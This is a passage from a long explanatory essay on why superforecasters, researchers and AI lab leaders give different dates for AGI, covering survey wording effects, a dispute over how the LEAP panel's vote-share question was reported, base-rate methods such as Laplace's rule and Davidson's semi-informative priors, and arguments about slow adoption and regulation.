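Asking people whether they agree with a statement, rather than asking for a probability, also changes the answer. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more, but 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, by the end of 2072. Among experts of all kinds, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain these differences. Some people seem willing to agree with a statement to which they would give less than a 50% probability, perhaps because the follow-up question gave a demanding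 definition of AGI, while the statement left readers to interpret the term themselves.

Small probabilities are the most sensitive to question wording. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites this as proof that wording can dominate an answer. One of LEAP's researchers replied that the problem is peculiar to measuring very low probabilities. The ESPAI results support that reply. Researchers' answers on extinction-level outcomes varied far less, with 38% to 51% giving such outcomes at least a 10% chance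 depending on the wording, as Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report. This makes the superforecasters' 1% chance of AGI by 2030 more suspect than their 2060 date.

LEAP asks panellists for the chance that most of the panel will *agree* AGI exists, so that the question can be scored. A forecaster therefore has to allow for the panel's mistakes as well as for the technology. Suppose she thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not AGI exists. If she believes AGI before 2100 is 87.5% likely, she should answer 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 80%, the figure both groups gave. If she expects the panel to be slow to recognise AGI, she should also expect agreement to come later than AGI itself. Panellists who simply reported their own beliefs about AGI would show neither effect, and nobody knows how many did.

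### The scenarios that LEAP misreported

The institute has already had trouble with questions of this type. In LEAP's first wave, it described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a human eight hours. In the "rapid" one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow".

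The institute's November 2025 white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario. Within days, Bouchard objected that the institute had left out the words "best matching", and a LEAP researcher accepted this complaint at once. Bouchard also objected that a forecast of a vote share is not a probability, since a model that predicts 55% of the vote for a candidate may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

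On 2 December Bouchard noted that the institute had corrected the paper, which now stated that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose "rapid". titotal had argued the case with the institute and then set out the arithmetic in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In his example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it if it is not. Her expected vote share is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. LEAP scored this question by squared error, which rewards a forecaster for giving the expected value, so 36% would be her best answer. Under a rule based on absolute error, her best answer would be the most likely share, 20%, which also differs from the 23% chance she gives rapid progress.

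Someone with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, because 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2 ≈ 0.23. If the panel were unanimous and accurate, the expected vote share would equal the probability, and the institute's original sentence would have been correct.

Few respondents probably did any of this in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly description. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, their answers are close to what readers wanted to know, but there is no way to tell them from the rest.

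Ezra Karger, for the institute, defended the format, arguing that a forecast about a future vote can be scored, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. He also thought the error did not greatly affect the paper's results, since each main finding rested on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted that the problem concerned one question out of 18, and proposed asking panellists for both their own probability and a prediction of the panel's verdict. This would meet Karger's aim but make the survey longer.

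Bouchard's original complaint remains unresolved. All three scenarios involve substantial progress, and the slow one includes household robots that load a dishwasher, so the list may have anchored panellists to high expectations. The LEAP researcher replied that "best matching" allows for worlds with slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

The 23% is therefore poor evidence of how likely experts or superforecasters think near-AGI is by 2030. Wave 8's AGI question asks for a probability and a year, which avoids the vote-share problem, although the panel still decides the outcome. The broader claim in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that most of its forecasts fall far short of lab leaders' warnings, rests on many other questions.

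### Splitting a twenty-year difference

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between an insider and a superforecaster comes from definitions. Jack Clark gives a 30% chance by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI will build its own successor unaided. If his first figure refers to the end of 2027 and the probability rises evenly through 2028, his median falls in the second half of 2028. The LEAP superforecasters' median for AGI is 2047, about 19 years later.

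Splitting those 19 years between the choice of target and real disagreement requires an insider's date for something like LEAP's target. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have in "maybe" five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035, with a midpoint around 2033. If Clark agreed with Hassabis, about 5 of the 19 years (2028 to 2033) would come from the choice of target and 14 (2033 to 2047) from real disagreement. At the ends of Hassabis's range, the choice of target would account for 2 or 7 years.

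This estimate assumes that two insiders from rival companies hold the same view, that Hassabis's phrase means the same as LEAP's definition, and that the panel recognises AGI as soon as it arrives. It also uses the superforecasters' conditional median, and using their later unconditional one would add some years to the real part of the gap. The Metaculus forecasters offer some support for a short definitional step, because they expected only one to five years between an AI that passes their general-AI questions and one that beats humans at everything.

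The gap splits differently if we use the superforecasters' own view of the distance between milestones. They expect eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and Clark's milestone, building a successor unaided, is clearly harder than that. If they also think it is easier than LEAP's AGI, they would date it between 2028 and 2047. A date halfway between, in 2037 or 2038, would make each part of the gap about nine and a half years, though this is only an illustration. Some superforecasters may even put Clark's milestone after AGI, because LEAP's definition allows failure on 10% of tasks while Clark's milestone allows no human help at all.

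On these numbers, definitions account for between a quarter and a half of the difference. The range is wide because insiders and superforecasters disagree about how far apart the milestones are. Someone who expects an AI that can do AI research to master the rest of office work within a few years will think the choice of milestone matters little. One XPT forecaster expected the last 5% of the problem to be much harder than the first 95%, so the choice would change his forecast by decades.

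### With the definition held fixed

Groups sometimes disagree even when they answer the same question. In the XPT, the groups were 14 years apart after reading the same four tests, and they also differed, though by less, on full substitution. The exception is the LEAP panel, whose two groups were only three years apart on one definition.

People who have spent years on the subject also disagree when they share a definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definition of an automated coder and work on the same model, but in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) their medians were mid-2028 and mid-2030. FutureSearch charted 15 forecasters, including Amodei and Hassabis, under a single definition of AGI, and their dates still differed. FutureSearch concedes that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them, so the chart controls for wording only loosely.

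Anthropic's forecast is a cleaner test of how much definitions matter. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the company's vague description of powerful AI specific enough that the forecast could be proved false, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true on that version. Redwood's researchers are hardly sceptics about AI, and the definition was no longer in dispute.

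Different definitions can hide part of a disagreement. Cotra proposes a milestone that she considers less open to argument than AGI: a population of AI systems that could maintain its own power plants, mine its own materials, make its own chips and keep copying itself if every human died. This is much harder than LEAP's target, which excludes physical work. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. The superforecasters expect LEAP's easier target in 2047, so the 11-year gap would be wider if both sides used the same definition.

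## Which historical comparisons do superforecasters start from?

Forecasters who agree on what AGI means can still give dates decades apart because they start from different historical comparisons. Those who compare AGI with other ambitious research projects start with a low chance of success in any given year, while those who compare it with the growth of computing power start with a trend that has been rising for decades. Superforecasters learn to choose a reference class before they look at the details, so their late dates may depend as much on that choice as on their beliefs about AI.

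The written rationales from the XPT, which Hadshar quotes at length, are the best record of the comparisons forecasters used in 2022. Each rationale summarised a whole team's discussion, so readers can't tell which superforecaster made which argument. One team said its members disagreed because some projected forward from the latest models while others looked back over about 75 years of over-optimistic predictions. Other teams cited driverless cars, or the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, which they thought had been too optimistic. One team listed the results of several formal models, including one by Tom Davidson that used base rates and gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

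LEAP's Technological Richter Scale question is more direct, because panellists pick a historical comparison for AI's impact by 2040. In summer 2025, superforecasters' most common choice was a "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards, which 38% thought most likely. By spring 2026 it was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, chosen by 43%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Many superforecasters had therefore changed their reference class within nine months.

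### Seventy years without success

The simplest base rate uses only the fact that AGI has not happened yet. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

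Most accounts date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting each year as a trial gives 70 failures by 2026, so the chance of failure next year is 71/72. If next year fails too, the chance of failure in the year after is 72/73, and so on. Over k years the chance of failing every time is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × (70 + k)/(71 + k) = 71/(71 + k),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one success within k years is therefore k/(71 + k). For 2050, k is 24 and the chance is 24/95, or about 25%. It reaches 50% when k is 71, in 2097. Under this rule the median wait is always about as long as the wait so far.

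*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows why this calculation is too generous. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Applied at the Dartmouth workshop with one-year trials, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year figure falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

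Davidson replaces the opening 50% with a *first-trial probability* of 1/N, taken from the record of similar undertakings. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next k years becomes k/(N + n + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Each value of N implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years. Davidson found that N affects the answer more than any other input, and forecasters get N from a reference class.

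### What each comparison implies

Davidson considers ambitious research goals the most informative class. He lists 11 that scientists and engineers eventually reached, with a median time of 75 years. The list leaves out goals that were pursued but never reached, so it can't be used directly to estimate when AGI will arrive, though its median, counted from 1956, gives 2031, close to many lab insiders' forecasts. To allow for failures, Davidson suggests a conservative estimate, in which a quarter of such goals succeed within 100 years (N = 300), and an optimistic one, in which half succeed within 50 (N = 50). With 70 failed years in the formula, the conservative estimate gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2050 and a median year of 2395. The optimistic estimate gives 17% and 2145.

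Economy-wide transformations are much rarer. If only agriculture and industry count, there have been two in roughly 10,000 years, or a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year, which would put AGI at about 0.5% by 2050. This calculation treats a year in the Bronze Age like a year today, although technology now advances far faster. Davidson weights each year by its technological progress and arrives at a ceiling of 1 in 130 a year for any transformative development. AGI is only one such development, so its own chance should be lower, which means less than 11% by 2050 and a median after 2225. With only two past cases, the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

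Unsolved mathematical conjectures have much better data. AI Impacts found that a notable open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. Applying that rate to AGI would give a 9% chance by 2050 and a median arrival year of 2265. Davidson gives this reference class the least weight because proving a theorem is not much like developing AGI.

Forecasters who distrust early dates more often cite the history of AI predictions. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected in 1967 that most of the problem of creating AI would be solved within a generation. Alexander describes Platt's Law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. A date that close still interests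 an audience, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it.

A 30-year forecast for AGI made in 2026 points to 2056, but the date may slip as it gets closer. Alexander compared the dates that AI researchers gave for 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022, and found that the median date had moved three years later in six years. If the AGI date slips at the same rate, AGI will arrive in 2086, 60 years after the forecast.

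This history is weaker evidence than it looks. Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed, even if AGI is only a day away. The failures show that some prominent people were too optimistic, but researchers as a group have a more mixed record. In Alexander's grading, six of the 2016 panel's milestone forecasts were too early and six were too late, while nine of the 2022 panel's were too late and none were too early. Platt's Law also no longer holds for published researchers, whose headline date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in December 2024.

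Some technologies stall near completion, which is a reason to expect delay even if progress so far has been real. One XPT team observed that in driverless cars, the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work. If AI is also 90% finished after 10% of the work, total effort has to grow tenfold. Davidson reports that the effective number of American researchers grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades. If total effort grows at 4.3% a year, the tenfold increase takes 55 years and AGI arrives around 2081. At 11%, it takes 22 years and AGI arrives around 2048. The 2048 date is close to the superforecasters' current median, but both dates assume that AI is 90% finished, which may be badly wrong.

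Driverless cars have started to spread again after a stall. In late 2024 they provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the background figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected 20% by 2030. A forecaster who uses driverless cars as the model for AI therefore has to estimate how long such a stall lasts.

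The record of steady economic growth does not imply a date for AGI. American output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through electrification, cars and computers, and world output has never grown by 15% in a single year. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 3% chance of such a year by 2100. Laplace's rule, applied in 2022 to two centuries without one, would have given 28%. The superforecasters evidently treated growth as a stable process with small variations, a much stronger assumption than the absence of past cases supports.

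Assuming that economic growth will stay in its normal range makes AGI unlikely only if AGI would cause explosive growth. The same superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, so most of them must have expected AGI to leave growth in that range, perhaps because firms and governments would adopt it slowly.

### Counting effort instead of years

AI research involved far more people and machines in 2020 than in 1960, so it is hard to defend treating the two years as equal trials. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other units in place of calendar years. Working in 2020, he focused on the chance of AGI by 2036. With calendar years as trials and N set to 300, there had been 64 failures and 16 trials remained, so the chance was 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%.

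He then made each trial a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. This follows a standard economic model of research, in which equal percentage increases in effort produce equal amounts of progress. If AI research grows by 11% a year and an ordinary field by 4.3%, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. Multiplying both past and future trials by 2.5 turns the 64 failures into 160 and the 16 future trials into 40. The chance is then 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials, but it raises the chance overall because the initial 300 stays the same.

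For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train one system. Davidson started the count with one dollar's worth of computing at 1956 prices. By 2020 computing had become about 100 billion times cheaper, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3. Together these amount to an increase of nearly 18 powers of ten in 64 years. Davidson assumed that prices would fall another hundredfold by 2036 and that the largest training run would then cost between $100 million and $100 billion. That would add between three and six powers of ten, so the 16 years to 2036 would contain between a fifth and a third as many trials as the previous 64.

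To set the odds for each of these trials, he treated one doubling of research effort as worth five doublings of computing power, based on OpenAI's measurements of how quickly better algorithms had cut the computation needed for image recognition. This gave about a 10% chance by 2036. He then gave half the weight to models that start counting trials only when computers became powerful enough to rival a brain. Those models ignore most of the past failures, so his estimate rose to 15%.

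Davidson's overall estimate, which combines all three units and puts a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (5% to 35%). Even with the most favourable of his three units, base rates alone point to much later dates than lab insiders give.

Spending on computing has since grown faster than Tom Davidson cautiously assumed in his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a level Davidson's lower-spending scenario did not reach until 2036. Faster growth raises the forecast because more trials are coming, but lowers it because more have already failed. Davidson told readers on a forum that his 8% would fall to about 4% if there was still no AGI at the end of 2028. Laplace's rule would give 10% for the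 eight years from 2029 through 2036.

Several XPT teams argued for later dates because AGI would need more than one breakthrough. Davidson tested a version of this by dividing AGI into independent parts, all of which researchers must complete. He kept the chance of success within the first 100 years the same, and found that the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Success in the first few decades is less likely with many parts, so more of the probability falls in later decades, including the present one. Needing many breakthroughs therefore justifies a later date only if the forecaster also thinks that many are still missing, and she can't learn that from base rates.

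### Trends are also a record of the past

Superforecasters who cite base rates and insiders who extend graphs can both claim to be taking the outside view. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, classifies Davidson's model as an outside view. It classifies Cotra's 2020 model of computing power, which gave a median of 2052, as an inside view because Cotra's model uses more detailed data. But much of that model extends trends in the price of computing and in spending, and someone can extend a trend without knowing its cause. The reference class is then quantities that have grown exponentially for years, and the base rate is how often such growth continues.

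Laplace's rule also applies to trends. Computing power for the largest training runs began growing very rapidly around 2012. If that growth has lasted 14 years, the rule implies a 75% chance (15/(15 + 5)) that it will last another five, and a 42% chance that it will last until 2047. So the rule that puts AGI at 2097 also implies that the main input to AI will probably keep growing rapidly into the 2030s.

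METR's time horizons show how early the resulting dates can be. In May 2026 METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% reliability. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings longer. The horizon would reach a working year in early 2031 if it doubled every six months, and in 2035 if it doubled every year. These are not dates for AGI, because a system that reliably completed year-long software projects might still fail LEAP's test in law or teaching. But they are far earlier than any date based on counting the years in which researchers have failed to build AGI.

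Teams in the XPT had reasonable objections to this kind of extrapolation. One pointed out that growth that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, and that nobody can find the turning point from the early part of the curve. Another noted that if spending on the largest training runs had followed its 2018 trend, it would have reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies could afford. Extrapolation has done fairly well on AI benchmarks since 2022, but a spending trend has to slow when companies can no longer fund it.

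The table puts the comparisons together, with chances by 2050 only where the formula gives one.

| Comparison | Base rate or pattern | Chance of AGI by 2050 | Median or implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | Even chance in the first year | 25% | 2097 |
| Research goals, optimistic | Half succeed within 50 years | 17% | 2145 |
| Research goals, conservative | A quarter succeed within 100 years | 6% | 2395 |
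| Economy-wide transformations | Less than 1 in 130 a year | Under 11% | After 2225 |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 a year | 9% | 2265 |
| Past AGI predictions | Always 30 years away, or slipping half a year each year | – | 2056 or 2086 |
| Stalled technologies | Last 10% takes 90% of the work | – | 2048 to 2081, if AI is 90% finished |
| Steady growth | No year of 15% world growth | – | None |
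| Time-horizon trend | Doubling every 6 to 12 months | – | 2031 to 2035, for year-long software tasks |

### Who chooses the class?

The forecaster chooses the reference class, and the method has no rule for deciding which class is right. Davidson says he picked his four classes because he could get a usable number from each, and that someone else's figures could reasonably differ from his by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested other classes.

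Even within one reference class, a forecaster has to decide which year to start counting from. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, Davidson gets a 19% chance of AGI by 2036 if the count starts in 2000 and 12% if it starts in 1956. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.23%. Giving less weight to ancient years, when technology barely changed, raises that to roughly 5%.

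Davidson checks his odds by applying them to other projects. He supposes that scientists are pursuing about ten technologies as transformative as AGI. The odds would be too high if they implied that several of these would arrive in the next decade. His expected number is below 0.5, and he concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100, though he puts little weight on the exact 1/100 figure.

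### When should a forecaster move away from it?

Another year without AGI should barely change a forecast. If N is 300, it lowers the annual chance from 1/370 to 1/371. Evidence about how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving should matter more, but Davidson deliberately left it out. He acknowledges that some people consider it the most important evidence available, and he intended his figures as a starting point for forecasters to adjust.

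Some evidence suggests that such adjustments improve forecasts. Alexander cites data that the forecaster Vasco Grilo collected on 1,373 yes-or-no Metaculus questions. Metaculus forecasts beat Laplace's rule both on AI questions and on questions in general, but by a smaller margin on AI (0.88 against 1.25 on the scoring rule used). Only 56 of the questions were about AI, and they may have been harder than the rest.

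By 2022, superforecasters had already moved away from base rates in both directions. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, lower than the 2% that calendar years and an N of 300 would have given. Their 75% chance for 2100 was far above Davidson's 20%. They must have judged that AI was too far from AGI to get there by 2030, but that its progress made AGI likely this century. They stayed close to base rates only on AI that could fully replace human labour, giving it a 13% chance by 2070, about what Davidson's model gave for AGI by 2060.

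By 2026 superforecasters had moved further. Their median answers in LEAP imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, after including the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100. The formula with N at 300 gives 5%, and Laplace's rule gives 23%. Going from 5% to 40% requires evidence about 12 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2047 as if it does not (a *likelihood ratio* of 12), and going from 23% to 40% requires a ratio of about 2. Part of the difference may come from the definition of AGI, since LEAP's is somewhat easier to meet than Davidson's. It allows failure on 10% of tasks and a cost five times that of a human.

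The starting point still matters after an adjustment that large. Suppose two superforecasters agree that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 12. If one started at 5% and the other at 23%, they end at about 40% and 78%. They could therefore agree about what recent AI progress means and still have median AGI dates many years apart.

In practice people may adjust much less, apparently staying close to their starting points even after a lot of news. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and worried specialists looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds about AI risk. Even the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of their 25-point gap.

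The best argument for starting from base rates is that they make the size of the adjustment visible. A forecaster who starts at 5% and ends at 40% is making a claim about the strength of the evidence, which other people can dispute. If she instead starts from an impressive demonstration, as Simon and Minsky did with the programs of their day, she has no obvious way to decide how much weight to give it. The Good Judgment Project's data on comparison classes also support starting from base rates, though only for short-range questions.

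Davidson also found from base rates that the failure to build AGI so far cannot by itself justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. To go lower on that evidence alone, someone would have had to believe in 1956, before the research started, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

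## Why do slow adoption and regulation push their dates later?

A forecaster can expect a laboratory to build a machine as capable as a good professional in the 2030s and still put AGI in the 2040s, if her definition requires that people can buy, afford or use the machine. Economists call the spread of a technology from its first working version to wide use *diffusion*, and in the past it has often taken decades. This is a good reason to expect AI to change the economy slowly, but a weaker reason to expect AGI late, because most definitions describe what a machine can do and leave out how many people use it.

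### Which dates depend on adoption

A machine could pass the XPT's four tests without anyone adopting it. The AI Futures Project's automated coder only has to be valuable to one company. AI Impacts asks published researchers whether machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which takes account of cost but not of whether people would allow machines to do the work. At the other extreme, world output can't rise 15% in a year unless firms everywhere use AI. In the XPT's follow-up survey, superforecasters thought growth that fast by 2070 was less than a third as likely as AI that could fully replace human labour.

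LEAP's definition falls between these extremes, because a system has to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Suppose a system first matches good professionals at fifty times their cost, and its cost then halves every year. The required tenfold fall would take log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years. With another year for testing and release, the system would meet LEAP's definition a little over four years after it first matched professionals in the laboratory. These assumptions are guesses, but delays of this size explain only a small part of the gap of nearly two decades with company leaders.

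Slow adoption can also hold back AI's capabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, point out that the chess program AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, whereas a company teaching a car to drive has to keep a fleet on the road for years. If teaching or social work resembles driving more than chess, AI will have to practise on real pupils and clients before it becomes good at those jobs, and slow adoption would delay AGI even if the test were purely one of capability.

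### The case that AI will spread slowly

The best-known argument that AI's effects will arrive slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so a normal technology can have enormous effects. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan divides the path to those effects into new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A large language model is a method, a code editor with AI built in is a product, and individuals using it to make simple apps is early adoption.

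Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A company trains a new model, someone turns it into a better legal research tool, and law firms then have to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most advances in generative AI so far belong to the first step, and they expect the full effects to take decades.

Their main historical example is electricity. Electric motors appeared in the 1880s, but factories became little more productive until the 1920s, according to an online summary of *AI as Normal Technology*. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric drive and left the rest of the factory alone, and that the large gains came when they redesigned production around the new motors. Steam was no faster, since British output per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s.

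Firms adopting AI must find out which tasks it does badly, how closely to supervise it, whom to hire and how to retrain their existing staff. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect this to take years even when the benefits are plain. They note that the business case for videoconferencing was much the same in 2019 as in 2023, but most firms acted on it only because of the pandemic.

Recent figures fit this account. The share of US firms using AI rose only from 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026, according to a Census question cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Half of firms would use AI by early 2031 if the share kept rising by half a point a month, or by spring 2029 if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Even then, AI could be doing very little of each firm's work.

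### The case that it will spread faster

Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, repeats their survey figure that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, which was faster adoption than the personal computer had. But those adults used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both sides can cite the survey, because many people use AI but it has changed little of what each of them does. The reply also argues that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

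In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a median arrival date of 2034. He also estimates the *diffusion gap*, the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most of them. Because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage, he halves this to a median of ten years, with a 25% chance of less than three.

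His main argument for a short gap is that AGI could install itself. Firms that bought computers also needed an IT department, security staff and specialist software, whereas AGI could do all of that work and train the human employees too. Today's adoption figures are no test of this idea, because they cover tools that people still have to install.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the first AGIs to be expensive and unreliable. If so, firms would be unlikely to trust one to reorganize the workplace it was put in. The disagreement is therefore partly about how good AI will be when it first meets the definition of AGI.

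Alexander's medians put AGI in 2034 and its wide use around 2044. The superforecasters' date of 2047, which assumes AGI arrives this century, is closer to his date for wide use, even though their question only required a product to be on sale. Some may have pictured a world that AGI had already changed, but nobody has asked them. Alexander also expects AI to pass the best human experts about four years after AGI, well before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. On his timeline, a forecaster who counted AGI as arriving only once it was used throughout the economy would date it after AI had passed those experts.

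### A survey that separates capability from growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about capability and economic effects separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the chance that an expert panel would pick each of three scenarios as the best match for AI at the end of 2030.

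The slow and rapid scenarios are much like LEAP's. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and outperforms every freelance programmer in the rapid one. In the moderate scenario, AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.

The researchers told respondents that these scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay its use. A capability counts only if AI matches today's humans on cost and reliability. Respondents then forecast annual growth in US output, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario came true.

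| Group | Slow / moderate / rapid | Growth, 2025–2029 | Same, if rapid | Growth, 2045–2049 | Same, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% / 47% / 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 38% / 46% / 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 45% / 42% / 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 41% / 41% / 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The probabilities are averages and the growth rates are medians. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario the lowest chance of any group, although the instructions excluded adoption from the question. If they followed those instructions, expectations of slow adoption can't explain their lower estimate. Their average was only three percentage points below the AI experts', and views within each group varied by much more than that.

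Expected delays show up in the growth forecasts. A superforecaster who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise her growth forecast for the late 2020s by only about 1.2 points, to 3.7%. That is less than the 4.06% the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, and far below 15%. Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow and uneven diffusion, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Superforecasters relied most on historical growth trends, which no other group put among its main reasons. So the typical superforecaster may expect steady growth without a detailed view of how firms adopt technology.

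Individual superforecasters disagreed widely. One expected firms to move slowly at first, because reliable systems take time to build and many managers would be unable to imagine how to use them, but he thought that by 2050 humans would still outperform AI in few professions. Another, who drew on Cotra's model, insiders' views and base rates, gave at least an even chance that AGI would push everyone out of the workforce by 2050.

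Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasters disagree about the economy of 2050 mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. That finding is about growth, employment and inequality, so it doesn't show that adoption causes the gap in AGI dates. It is also limited by its sample, since only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI experts contacted (about 3%) finished the survey, compared with 38 of 54 superforecasters.

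### Multiplying the hurdles

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give AGI by 2043 a far lower probability than superforecasters do. They wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges had put that probability between about 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting competitions, so he is neither a typical lab insider nor a typical sceptic from outside the field. One of the two men mentions in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that he was also among the eleven sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate on AI risk. Nine of those sceptics were superforecasters.

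By *transformative AGI* they mean AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale. They list ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened:

- **Software:** researchers find the algorithms (60%) and a way for AI to learn skills faster than people do (40%). Together: 24%.
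- **Hardware:** running costs fall below $25 an hour (16%), good robots become cheap (60%), and industry builds enough chips and power stations (46%). Together: about 4.4%.
- **Society:** neither human regulation (70%) nor AI's own warnings (90%) stop progress, and nor do war (70%), pandemics (90%) or depressions (95%). Together: about 38%.

The product is 0.24 × 0.044 × 0.38 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

Most of the pessimism comes from the 16% for running costs. The paper gives an 80% chance that AGI will need within a factor of 10,000 of the computation a human brain uses. Current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and the paper projects at most a hundredfold improvement in 15 years. AGI would therefore have to run on at most about a thousandth of the brain's computation. If the 80% is spread evenly over the eight powers of ten and the rest is split equally between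 the two tails, the chance of that is about 20%, close to the paper's 16%.

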